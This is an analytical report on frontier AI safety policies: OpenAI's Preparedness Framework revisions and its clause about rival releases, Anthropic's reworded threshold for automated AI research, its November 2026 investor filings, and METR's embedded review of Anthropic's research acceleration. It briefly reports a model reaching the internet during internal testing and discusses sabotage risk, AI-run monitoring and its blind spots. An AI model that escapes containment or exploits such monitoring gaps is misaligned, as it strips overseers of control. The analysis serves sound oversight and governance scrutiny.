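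### Rewriting the framework

On August 18, between its first finding on Astra and the final determination, OpenAI announced that it would change the Preparedness Framework. It wrote that it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing document. Constantin called this a rewrite, and eWeek wrote that OpenAI was "rewriting the whole thing", but OpenAI had promised only to "evolve" the framework.

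OpenAI did not move the threshold, though revising its rules while applying them invites suspicion. It judged Astra by the definition it had published in April 2025, and the result was inconvenient for the company. It also had a good reason to revise the framework, which mostly covers what to do before release, because the Hugging Face incident happened during internal testing. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident, which shows how important it is to have safeguards during internal testing too.

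By early December 2026, OpenAI still did not appear to have replaced the April 2025 text with its revision, so the published instruction for a Critical model was still to halt until OpenAI had specified the standards. OpenAI has instead described its practices in separate posts. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on a November post by OpenAI, describes some of these practices. OpenAI trains models in environments without an internet connection, work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and staff can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

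These measures are far more concrete than anything the Preparedness Framework prescribes for Critical models. If OpenAI moved them into the framework, it would have the beginnings of a Critical standard that outsiders could hold it to. For now, OpenAI can change the measures without amending its policy. The legal force of such a standard would also be unclear, because the framework is not OpenAI's official policy under California's law, and OpenAI writes that its practices under the framework sometimes go beyond what the law requires.

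### If a rival goes first

The April 2025 text also has a clause that could weaken the safeguards for a Critical model. If another company develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. The reasoning is that strict safeguards on one model prevent less harm when attackers can use another.

Fortune (2025) took this to mean that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause does cover Critical models, but it does not allow OpenAI to drop its safeguards altogether. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done and judge that adjusting its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to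 support that claim. OpenAI's own summary, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), is less complete than Fortune's on the clause's scope, since it mentions only a rival's "high-risk system" and omits "Critical".

These conditions make the clause stricter than Google's similar one, but they still let the least careful company lower the standard for the rest. If a rival released a Critical model with almost no protection, OpenAI could make its own standard much weaker and still be more protective than the rival. OpenAI has since asked governments for "harmonized frameworks" for AI companies, and a shared minimum standard would make such a clause less necessary.

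The clause is also hardest to apply at the Critical level, because OpenAI would have to establish how well a rival protects a model during development. It would face the same obstacles as outsiders trying to check OpenAI's own training pauses.

OpenAI did not announce an adjustment for Astra, so it presumably didn't use the clause. But the framework also lets rivals' models influence a release less visibly. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the danger that other companies' models already pose. The framework does not require OpenAI to disclose how much weight the group gives this risk. OpenAI could therefore accept weaker safeguards because of a rival's model without invoking the clause that would require it to say so.

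## Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model first. In February 2026, Anthropic went further by making its promises to delay dangerous models depend on what its rivals do. Those promises now also depend on a single capability threshold, for AI systems that do AI research. Anthropic has reworded this threshold several times since 2025, and in November 2026 it told investors that it had met the threshold.

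The threshold exists because AI systems that do most of the work of improving AI could make each generation arrive sooner than the last, and a company might not have time to test and secure one model before it builds the next. Anthropic is also concerned about automated research in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons development, where fast progress could upset the balance of power between countries. For now the company assesses only AI research, which probably suits current models best and is easier to assess.

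### The entry-level researcher

Anthropic added its first threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. A model crossed the lower threshold, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level AI research work, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate the scaling of AI systems. Once a model crossed the lower threshold, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the most immediate risks from a model with harmful goals of its own and explaining how the company had reduced them.

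Someone has to judge whether a model has automated "entry-level research work", because no benchmark covers a whole job. A model can write code much faster than a new graduate and still be worse at noticing that a project has gone wrong. The wording still seems more concrete than "significantly help" in Anthropic's threshold for biological weapons, because a research company knows what its junior staff do.

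Anthropic judged both Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 to be below the threshold. When it explained the second decision, on February 10, 2026, Anthropic said the threshold was becoming harder to rule out, and that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Anthropic had been in a similar position with Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons, and had treated that model as over the threshold. The same rule applied to automated AI research, but this time Anthropic kept to its finding that the models were below the threshold. It promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and published the one for Opus 4.6 along with the February decision.

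A sabotage report serves much of the same purpose as the affirmative case would have, so the practical difference was probably small. But Anthropic could present the report as something extra while the threshold officially remained uncrossed. A precautionary designation, like the one it made for Opus 4, would have been more consistent.

### Version 3 and the promise to pause

Two weeks later, on February 24, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, which dropped the entry-level threshold. The new threshold, which Anthropic called a working definition, was a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". That is a much higher bar than doing a junior researcher's job. Anthropic no longer had to rule out that a model had reached the lower threshold, just as it was finding this hard to do.

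The timing looks bad, but version 3.0 still covers some less capable models. It added a separate category for AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage. These systems need only "moderate" autonomy to qualify, and Anthropic expected the first ones to be models used inside AI companies. The company must describe the risk from these models in its regular reports, whether or not they can replace anyone. This is arguably a better trigger for studying sabotage than the old one, since a model can tamper with research without being able to do all of a researcher's work.

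The larger change was to what Anthropic commits to do when a model crosses a threshold. In its log of policy versions, Anthropic describes the October 2024 policy as maintaining a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". This commitment held regardless of what other companies did. Version 3.0 replaced it with a table that lists, for each threshold, what Anthropic plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

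Anthropic also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals "are not hard commitments", and a risk report every three to six months. In each report, it assesses the danger from all its public models and some internal ones, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risks.

Anthropic gives two reasons for the change. The first is that if one company paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for. The second is that Anthropic found lists of required controls for future models too rigid, and now prefers to describe the argument a company should be able to make about its safeguards.

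Some promises to delay survive in an appendix, but they depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will imminently have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
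| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument for its safety | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, delaying as needed |
| A competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" describes a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, so a model that crosses only the biological threshold does not trigger the first two promises.

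The table omits a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic does not commit to delaying in that case, even though it prompted the rewrite of the policy. The standards of evidence also make delay less likely, because Anthropic has to delay only when it has "clear" or "strong" evidence about its competitors, which, according to the appendix, it will seldom have. Uncertainty about a model counted in favor of stronger safeguards under the 2025 policy, but under version 3.0, uncertainty about competitors means that Anthropic does not have to wait.

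### Rules or published arguments?

Anthropic's argument about competition has some force. A company that pauses alone reduces only the danger that it creates itself. A company that expects to abandon its rule under pressure should also say so beforehand, because governments and the public may otherwise rely on a promise it will not keep.

Fixed rules can also measure the wrong things. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, which hardly matters. Much more importantly, it also found that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or picking the best of several attempts.

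Anthropic's risk reports have already produced information that a rule about pausing would not. According to a blogger's reading, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the second report disclosed that the classifiers guarding against chemical and biological weapons had an eleven-month gap that Anthropic had not noticed earlier. These classifiers were the main new protection for Claude Opus 4. Mowshowitz had been skeptical of the reports but changed his mind. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, published on thezvi, he credits Anthropic with disclosing alarming facts that it did not have to reveal, provided that it is not leaving out the worst of them.

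Publishing an argument does not stop a release. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and decide on the plans that depend on it. Anthropic admits that companies may disagree widely about what a good assessment is. It would like third parties to judge these arguments, but writes that no well-established organizations or procedures exist for reviewing reports like its own.

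Version 3.0 does contain one internal check. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly on the grounds that competitors' models are already dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the risk report, and Anthropic must explain how its models and protections compare with its competitors'. The check is useful, but the people who apply it belong to Anthropic or to a body that Anthropic created.

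The main weakness in the case for version 3.0 is that Anthropic could have published the reports and still kept its commitment to pause, with an exception for when a reckless competitor is close behind. OpenAI's clause about rivals works roughly like this. Anthropic instead removed the general rule and kept a few special cases. In April it added a sentence to the appendix saying that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances too, but Anthropic alone decides whether to do so.

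### What counts as doubling

The February definition of the research threshold was ambiguous. A model that "compresses two years of progress into one" could be one that doubles the rate at which AI capabilities improve or one that doubles researchers' productivity. Anthropic chose the first meaning in version 3.1, on April 2. It said on its website that the change did not significantly alter the policy's substance, but in the policy's own log it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold.

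The choice matters because doubling researchers' productivity is easier than doubling the pace of progress. Researchers who write code twice as fast still have to wait for experiments to finish and for chips to arrive, so their company may progress only slightly faster.

Anthropic revised the definition again in version 3.4, which took effect on July 8. A company now meets the threshold in either of two ways. The first is to have models that could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers "at competitive costs". Anthropic defines this as within a factor of five, so the models could cost up to five times as much as the staff and still count.

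The second way is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has several conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling of the rate at which AI capabilities improve overall.
- The rate must be double what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- Anthropic must find it plausible that much of the doubling comes from automating research or engineering, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or generally higher productivity.
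- If the trend continues, it must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Anthropic illustrates the doubling with an example. Suppose that in a normal year the computing power a company uses and the efficiency of its algorithms each triple. This is a 9-fold increase in what Anthropic calls effective scale (3 × 3). To double the rate of progress, the company must fit two such years into one. Because each year's growth multiplies the last, this takes an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

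The example also shows how demanding the threshold is. AI researchers can improve algorithms, but they cannot easily get more chips. If computing power still grew 3-fold in a year, reaching 81-fold would require a 27-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency, or three normal years of algorithmic progress. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, algorithms would improve 9-fold and the total would be 27-fold. That is only one and a half times the normal rate, well short of the threshold.

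The July revision also settled what happens if AI speeds up research while something else slows it down. Suppose progress would have fallen from 9-fold to 3-fold a year without AI, but AI keeps it at 9-fold. AI has doubled the rate compared with what it would have been, but the company is moving no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this does not count, because the slowdown might keep canceling out the help from AI, leaving progress steady.

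That is reasonable for a threshold meant to catch the start of runaway improvement, which Anthropic calls "dramatic recursive self-improvement". However, a company in this position would depend on AI for half of its progress, and the slowdown could end. Anthropic writes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It also doesn't name a measure of overall capability, so two people could accept the definition and still disagree about whether progress had doubled.

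### The August risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out in mid-August and described the company's models as of July 15, a week after the new definition took effect. It rated the risk from automated research as low, as the first report had, but less confidently, partly because the models had reached the top of Anthropic's best task-based tests. Those tests can no longer show how much closer a new model is to the threshold.

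Anthropic therefore relied more on what was happening inside the company. Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code going into Anthropic's production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic believed that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two.

The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of the threshold, because writing code is only one step in research and often not the slowest. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic's leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of "less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speedup in 2025, though it considered its own models a key reason the faster trends had continued.

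This kind of attribution is the least certain part of the assessment. Anthropic's staff, budget and computing power have all grown along with its use of Claude, and nobody can rerun the year without Claude to see the difference. The definition makes some allowance for this by requiring only that it be "plausible" that automation is responsible, which is much easier to establish than that it is likely.

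Anthropic's conclusion was also a close call. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), outside reviewers agreed that the risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed what they call Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both can be true because a company's research can start to speed up well before its models can cause a catastrophe.

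### The filings of November

Anthropic's next statements about the threshold appeared in documents for investors. The company was preparing to list its shares on the stock market, and a prospectus has to warn buyers about risks to the business. The warnings changed quickly:

| Date (2026) | Document | What Anthropic stated |
|---|---|---|
| October 26 | Original prospectus | It might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
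| November 2 | First amendment | It had failed to notice one in time before. It "may imminently meet" the threshold, but no current model exceeded it |
| November 9 | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | That model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| November 10 | Second amendment | Anthropic had met the threshold |

Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on November 2. According to IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic explained in the filing that it might soon meet the threshold, based on internal measurements and expectations for the next generation of models. Eight days later, in Amendment No. 2, Anthropic dropped the statement that no current model exceeded the threshold. As Zinner quotes it, the company based its determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall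 rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

The system card and the filing are consistent. The system card concerns one model, while the filing concerns the pace of the whole company, and the definition lets Anthropic count a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed. Counting expected doublings makes sense because, as Anthropic points out, much of its evidence comes from "lagging indicators", and a benchmark trend shows faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. A company that waited for proof would learn about the acceleration too late to prepare for it, which is a problem with Google's critical level for AI research.

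A determination based on a forecast is much harder to check, though. In the filing, Anthropic does not specify which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when. METR had seen some of the company's forecasts but could not publish them. Outsiders can't test the forecast against Claude Mythos 5.2 either, because Anthropic says the forecast isn't based on current models.

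Investors might also question Anthropic's motive for disclosing the determination. A week after the determination, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered 825 million shares at an expected price of $70 to $78, or about $58 billion to $64 billion in total. IT之家 noted that skeptics would see talk of self-improving AI as a sales pitch. The skeptics could be right, but a company can also get into legal trouble for omitting a known risk from a prospectus, and Anthropic put the disclosure among its warnings. Securities law may well have made the company disclose its determination sooner than its safety policy would have. Two days after the filing, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

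### What the determination triggers

Anthropic wrote in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications". According to the text of its policy, they are surprisingly small.

Anthropic's clearest duty is to give at least one external reviewer a nearly complete version of a risk report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that readers cannot meaningfully judge its conclusions. The reviewer then has 30 days to publish an assessment, which includes whether the omissions were reasonable.

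A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that "it crosses the threshold for automated AI R&D". This wording fits the first way of meeting the threshold, in which models could replace the research staff. It fits the second way poorly, because that depends on the company's rate of progress, which is not a property of a model. In November, Anthropic concluded that the company had met the threshold but that its newest released model had not. Under a literal reading of the definition, Anthropic then had no highly capable model, and a report on its existing models would not need an outside review.

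The policy's main table supports the opposite reading. It describes the threshold as "intended to reflect our definition of *highly capable* models" and lists outside review among the things Anthropic will do once it reaches the threshold. But a footnote says the column listing these actions only summarizes commitments made elsewhere in the policy and adds none, which again supports reading the rule literally.

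On the most sensible reading, the models that Anthropic expects to bring the acceleration will count as highly capable once they exist. Review would then become mandatory with the first heavily redacted risk report that covers one. Anthropic publishes these reports at most six months apart, so the next is due by mid-February 2027, which may be too early to include such a model. Anthropic could also arrange a review voluntarily, as it did with METR in August, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand one since April.

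The promises about competitors are easier to apply. The first covers a highly capable model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", which seems to match a determination about future models. But Anthropic must delay only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it is hard to see how Anthropic could get that evidence about OpenAI and Google. The second promise applies only if there is strong evidence that all such competitors are well protected, which is no easier to get. Anthropic can therefore reach its most serious threshold without having to slow down.

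What remains is a list of things that Anthropic plans to do for models at this level:

- Complete "moonshot" research projects on security against the world's best-equipped attackers.
- Keep records of all critical AI development in one place, and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behavior by employees or models. Anthropic calls this "eyes on everything".
- Examine Claude's behavior systematically, including by studying its internal workings and testing whether the examination itself can be fooled.
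- Become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for finding them.

Anthropic had made progress on some of these before November. It had launched the moonshot projects by April, though that is much easier than completing them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company reached its goal on finding jailbreaks on October 6, almost three months early, with an automated system that it compared with bug bounties for its biological weapons classifiers.

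The records may be the most important item on the list. Anthropic warned investors that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude takes over more of the work, to the point where people might struggle to understand or control those processes. A complete log would help only if someone can interpret it, and Anthropic plans to use AI for that too. If the models checking the research share the faults of the models doing it, they could miss the problems they are supposed to find.

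Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are much stricter. A company at this threshold should be able to argue that even attackers backed by a leading state could not do much more harm by stealing its models. It should also be able to restrain its own staff, "up to and including the company's CEO". In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its security standard for Claude Opus 4 had to cover. It now thinks that a company at the research threshold needs protection against all insiders, but it does not promise to have that protection itself.

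### What Anthropic did next

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company was slowing down anyway. It had postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

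The two-week waiting period addresses the research threshold most directly. A company that immediately uses a new model to develop its successor may speed up before anyone has studied how the model behaves. Two weeks is short for such a study, but Anthropic's staff can hold the company to a fixed number. The training delay is more striking but probably has less effect than its length suggests, because smaller-scale research continues during the delay and Anthropic can use the results when training starts.

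Amodei describes these steps as voluntary, and under version 3.4 they are. The policy that Anthropic gave up in February would have required it to stop if it crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards, and to wait until it had them. Under the new policy, Anthropic decides how long the delay lasts and what conditions must be met to end it. Outsiders can't confirm when a training run was supposed to begin, so they have to take the company's word that it postponed one.

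Anthropic may soon write firmer rules. According to IT之家, Anthropic said in the November 2 filing that it was considering a policy change that would keep humans in control of developing frontier models. It also promised a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The postponed training run could begin that same month, so it matters whether the framework comes out first. Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2 but still listed version 3.4, from July, as the current policy.

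## METR's inside review of Anthropic's research threshold

On November 5, 2026, five days before Anthropic told investors it had met its threshold for automated AI research, METR published two documents on the same question. One reviews what Anthropic's August risk report said about automated research. The other, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), gives METR's own estimate of how fast the company was moving and how much of that speed came from AI.

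METR could read internal records and question the people who worked with them, while critics of the other companies mostly had to compare published scores with published rules. But METR could not publish everything it learned, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### What METR could see and publish

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment, puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR's staff held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees. By October, six METR employees had workspace and company equipment at Anthropic and could use Anthropic's internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

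Anthropic gave METR a private version of the August risk report and a large amount of internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list, which includes measurements from the main stages of training, the computing power used in each area, benchmark scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was helping, and forecasts for a future model. METR also looked at headcount and how much employees used AI.

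METR got more access than it expected, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), although Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR did not try the unreleased models itself, and had not asked to. So while it could reanalyze Anthropic's scores, it had to trust that Anthropic had run the tests properly.

Anthropic did not pay METR, but it gave METR free access to its models, which METR used mostly to analyze data. METR had other funding, and in August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. METR also disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

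METR depends on Anthropic more for access than for money. It acknowledged that criticizing redactions could make companies less willing to give it access again. Evaluators can't do this kind of work without access, so they are under pressure even when nobody mentions it.

METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information from both documents. In return, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information.

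Anthropic also had some control over the questions. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but a review is less independent when the company can withdraw a question after work has begun.

### How METR estimated "twice as fast"

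Bot Mutiny and Brinsa report these main figures:

| What METR looked at | Figure | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of Anthropic's benchmark index since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% confidence interval) |
| The same comparison with other ways of analyzing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Most fit the data about equally well |
| The same comparison with models from all developers | 1.4 times | Two explanations for the lower figure |
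| One of the leading indicators in Anthropic's private August report | 1.97 times | METR's calculation from Anthropic's figures |
| How much faster staff felt they worked with AI | About 12 times | Informal polls |
| METR's overall judgment of the pace in October 2026 | About 2 times | 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR |
| Share of the acceleration due to AI | About 80% | A subjective estimate |

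A single benchmark can't track progress over several years, because models eventually score close to the maximum and the test can no longer distinguish between them. Anthropic instead uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, designed by the research group Epoch AI, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly this score rose before and after October 2025. If, for example, it had risen 10 points a year before that date and 19 points a year since, the ratio would be 1.9, meaning that one year now brings nearly as much progress as two years did before.

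The estimate depends partly on models the public has never used. To place internal and public models on the same timeline, METR dated an unreleased model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it. The newer internal models make it much harder to argue that there was a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. Mowshowitz writes that one could argue this from the public models alone. The internal models also raised the estimate to 1.9 from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card.

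The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the estimate's uncertainty because it only covers the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of which models to include and, more fundamentally, the lack of a natural unit for capability. Whether ten points near the top of the index represent as much progress as ten points near the bottom depends on assumptions about the spread of difficulty among tasks. METR tried other assumptions and got estimates from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, so the scores are least informative for the newest models, which matter most here.

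METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 it got when it included other developers. Anthropic may have understated its earlier models' scores, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case their scores are presumably the problem. METR did not decide between the two. The answer matters because a company moving at 1.4 times its old pace is far below the threshold.

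METR's overall judgment therefore drew on evidence beyond the index, some of which the public can't see. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz reports that the team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so they probably weren't just looking for a dramatic result.

METR limited this conclusion to "well-specified tasks", meaning tasks with a clear goal and a gradable result. A model can get much better at these tasks without improving as much at deciding which experiments are worth running, and METR considered the link between performance on such tasks and broader abilities uncertain. News coverage tended to omit this condition. AP (2026), for example, reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

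### What else could explain the speed

METR saw Anthropic's data on training compute and was confident that faster growth in compute, the easiest alternative explanation, had not caused the acceleration.

Hiring is harder to rule out as a cause of the speedup. One researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor. Another said that programming a single idea once took a day or two, so staff left some experiments untried, but that with AI they now tested far more ideas. Both accounts can be true, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speedup came from AI.

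Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow before late 2025, in which case a return to its normal pace would look like an acceleration.

METR concluded that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of it, perhaps 80%. These judgments are compatible because AI could have become the main cause during the year as the models improved. METR had looked closely at the evidence, but the 80% figure is still a guess, and METR called it substantially uncertain.

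The polls of Anthropic's staff gave a much higher number, but they measured how much staff thought the best internal model sped up their own work. Staff voted with emoji reactions in Slack, the company's chat program, and their average estimate was about 12 times. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the estimate is right, research may speed up by less, because staff still have to wait for training runs and their experiments may still fail.

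Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a figure of around 12 is roughly what one should expect. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Her argument has three steps:

- If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, the methods for building models have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.
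- Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labor grows, the increase in labor has to be the square of the increase in progress. Speeding up progress on methods by a factor of 2 to 3 therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much labor.
- The easy discoveries also run out sooner when research moves faster. Keeping up the new pace for several months takes still more labor, perhaps 10 times the original amount.

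This check is useful because it shows that a 12-fold speedup for individuals and a doubling for the whole company can both be true. It is weak evidence that either number is correct. Cotra's model of research is very simple, and modest changes to its assumptions would give a very different answer. People are also bad at estimating their own productivity, as METR noted when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey.

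### Low risk, but perhaps over the threshold

In its review of the August risk report, METR agreed with Anthropic that "catastrophic risks from July 15th models were low", but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

The threshold is only an early warning, since AI can make a company's researchers much faster without replacing them. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that this might come soon.

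METR and Anthropic were closer on whether the models had crossed the threshold than their public statements suggest. Anthropic put the speedup below a factor of 2 in the public version of its August report but was less definite in the private one, as Brinsa recounts. Its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", which is almost the same as METR's conclusion.

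METR's 1.97 came from figures in that private version. METR suggested that Anthropic would have told readers more by writing "roughly two" than "less than two". The criticism is fair, because a speedup of 1.2 is also less than two, and readers of the public report could not tell whether the estimate was closer to 1.2 or to 1.97. Nobody could have discovered that it was close to two by comparing the public report with the policy, so this finding is one of the clearest benefits of METR's access.

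The two sides thus had similar facts, and much of their disagreement was about how to describe an estimate so close to the threshold. How a company should treat such uncertainty also matters. Under the rule Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4 in 2025, the company would have acted as though the model had crossed the threshold if a crossing was plausible. For the research threshold in August, Anthropic instead reported its best estimate, which was slightly below the threshold.

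People who accept all of METR's figures can still disagree about whether they meet Anthropic's definition of the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, by comparing the current pace with the pace before AI contributed much to research. But Anthropic's definition also requires progress to be twice as fast as the company would expect without significant help from AI, and METR's central figures don't clearly meet that condition.

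Suppose Anthropic's old rate of progress is 1 and its new rate is 2. If AI caused 80% of the increase, other factors caused the remaining 0.2, so the rate without AI would have been 1.2. The actual rate is about 1.7 times that (2 ÷ 1.2). For the ratio to reach 2 with the same share for AI, Anthropic would have to be progressing at about 2.7 times its old rate. That is within the range that would not have surprised METR, so a crossing remains plausible. The calculation assumes that the effects of AI and other factors add together, and that progress without AI would not have slowed as good ideas became harder to find. If it would have slowed, the ratio would be higher.

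METR's baseline causes a similar problem. METR compared the new pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's definition uses the fastest sustained pace before AI helped much. If progress over some earlier run of several model generations was faster than METR's average, the acceleration is smaller by Anthropic's standard than by METR's. The definition also covers overall capabilities, whereas METR measured performance on well-specified tasks.

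METR's estimate of "about twice" is for October, but its review of the risk report covers the models Anthropic had on July 15. If the pace was still increasing, the October figure overstates how fast Anthropic was moving in July. Anthropic's November determination doesn't settle the question about July either, because the company based it on models it expected to build.

Sam McCandlish, who helps make these decisions as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, did not contest METR's account. He wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. His response is some reassurance that METR had not misunderstood the data, but it also makes it harder to explain why Anthropic's public answer in August was firmer than the one in its private report.

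### What Anthropic removed

METR reports that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld items include key intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms were improving, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts.

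The missing details about bottlenecks are particularly important for predicting what happens next. Mowshowitz takes METR to have found no bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further. If that is right, it may be the most worrying finding in the assessment, but readers can't examine the analysis behind it. They also can't see why METR thought AI had become the main cause of the speedup.

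Anthropic told METR that the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues more generally that some information relevant to safety would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The argument is stronger here than for most trade secrets, because if Anthropic has found ways for AI to speed up research, publishing them could help every other company accelerate too, which would spread the risk that the threshold is about.

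However, secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and Anthropic alone decided what to remove. No third party judged whether each redaction was necessary. Anthropic could also have left more numbers unredacted while keeping its methods secret. The figure of 1.97, for example, shows how close Anthropic was to the threshold without revealing how it got there.

Outsiders can check the outline of METR's case by looking for an acceleration among released models in Epoch AI's published index and by comparing METR's figures with the wording of the threshold. But they have to trust METR and Anthropic about the scores of unreleased models, the training data used to rule out computing power as the cause, and the figures behind the 1.97. They have to trust METR alone on how the evidence fits together, and METR wrote that the public had to rely on its judgment "much more than would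 be ideal".

METR had the right to disclose the redactions, so readers know that it had reasons for its conclusion other than the benchmark index. Without that disclosure, the index would look like METR's main reason, and critics could reasonably reject the conclusion because the index supports any value from 1.1 to 2.9.

The hidden evidence may not be decisive. METR cautions that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about how to combine it. Another evaluator with the same access might have reached a different estimate, and the public would have had no good way to choose between the two.

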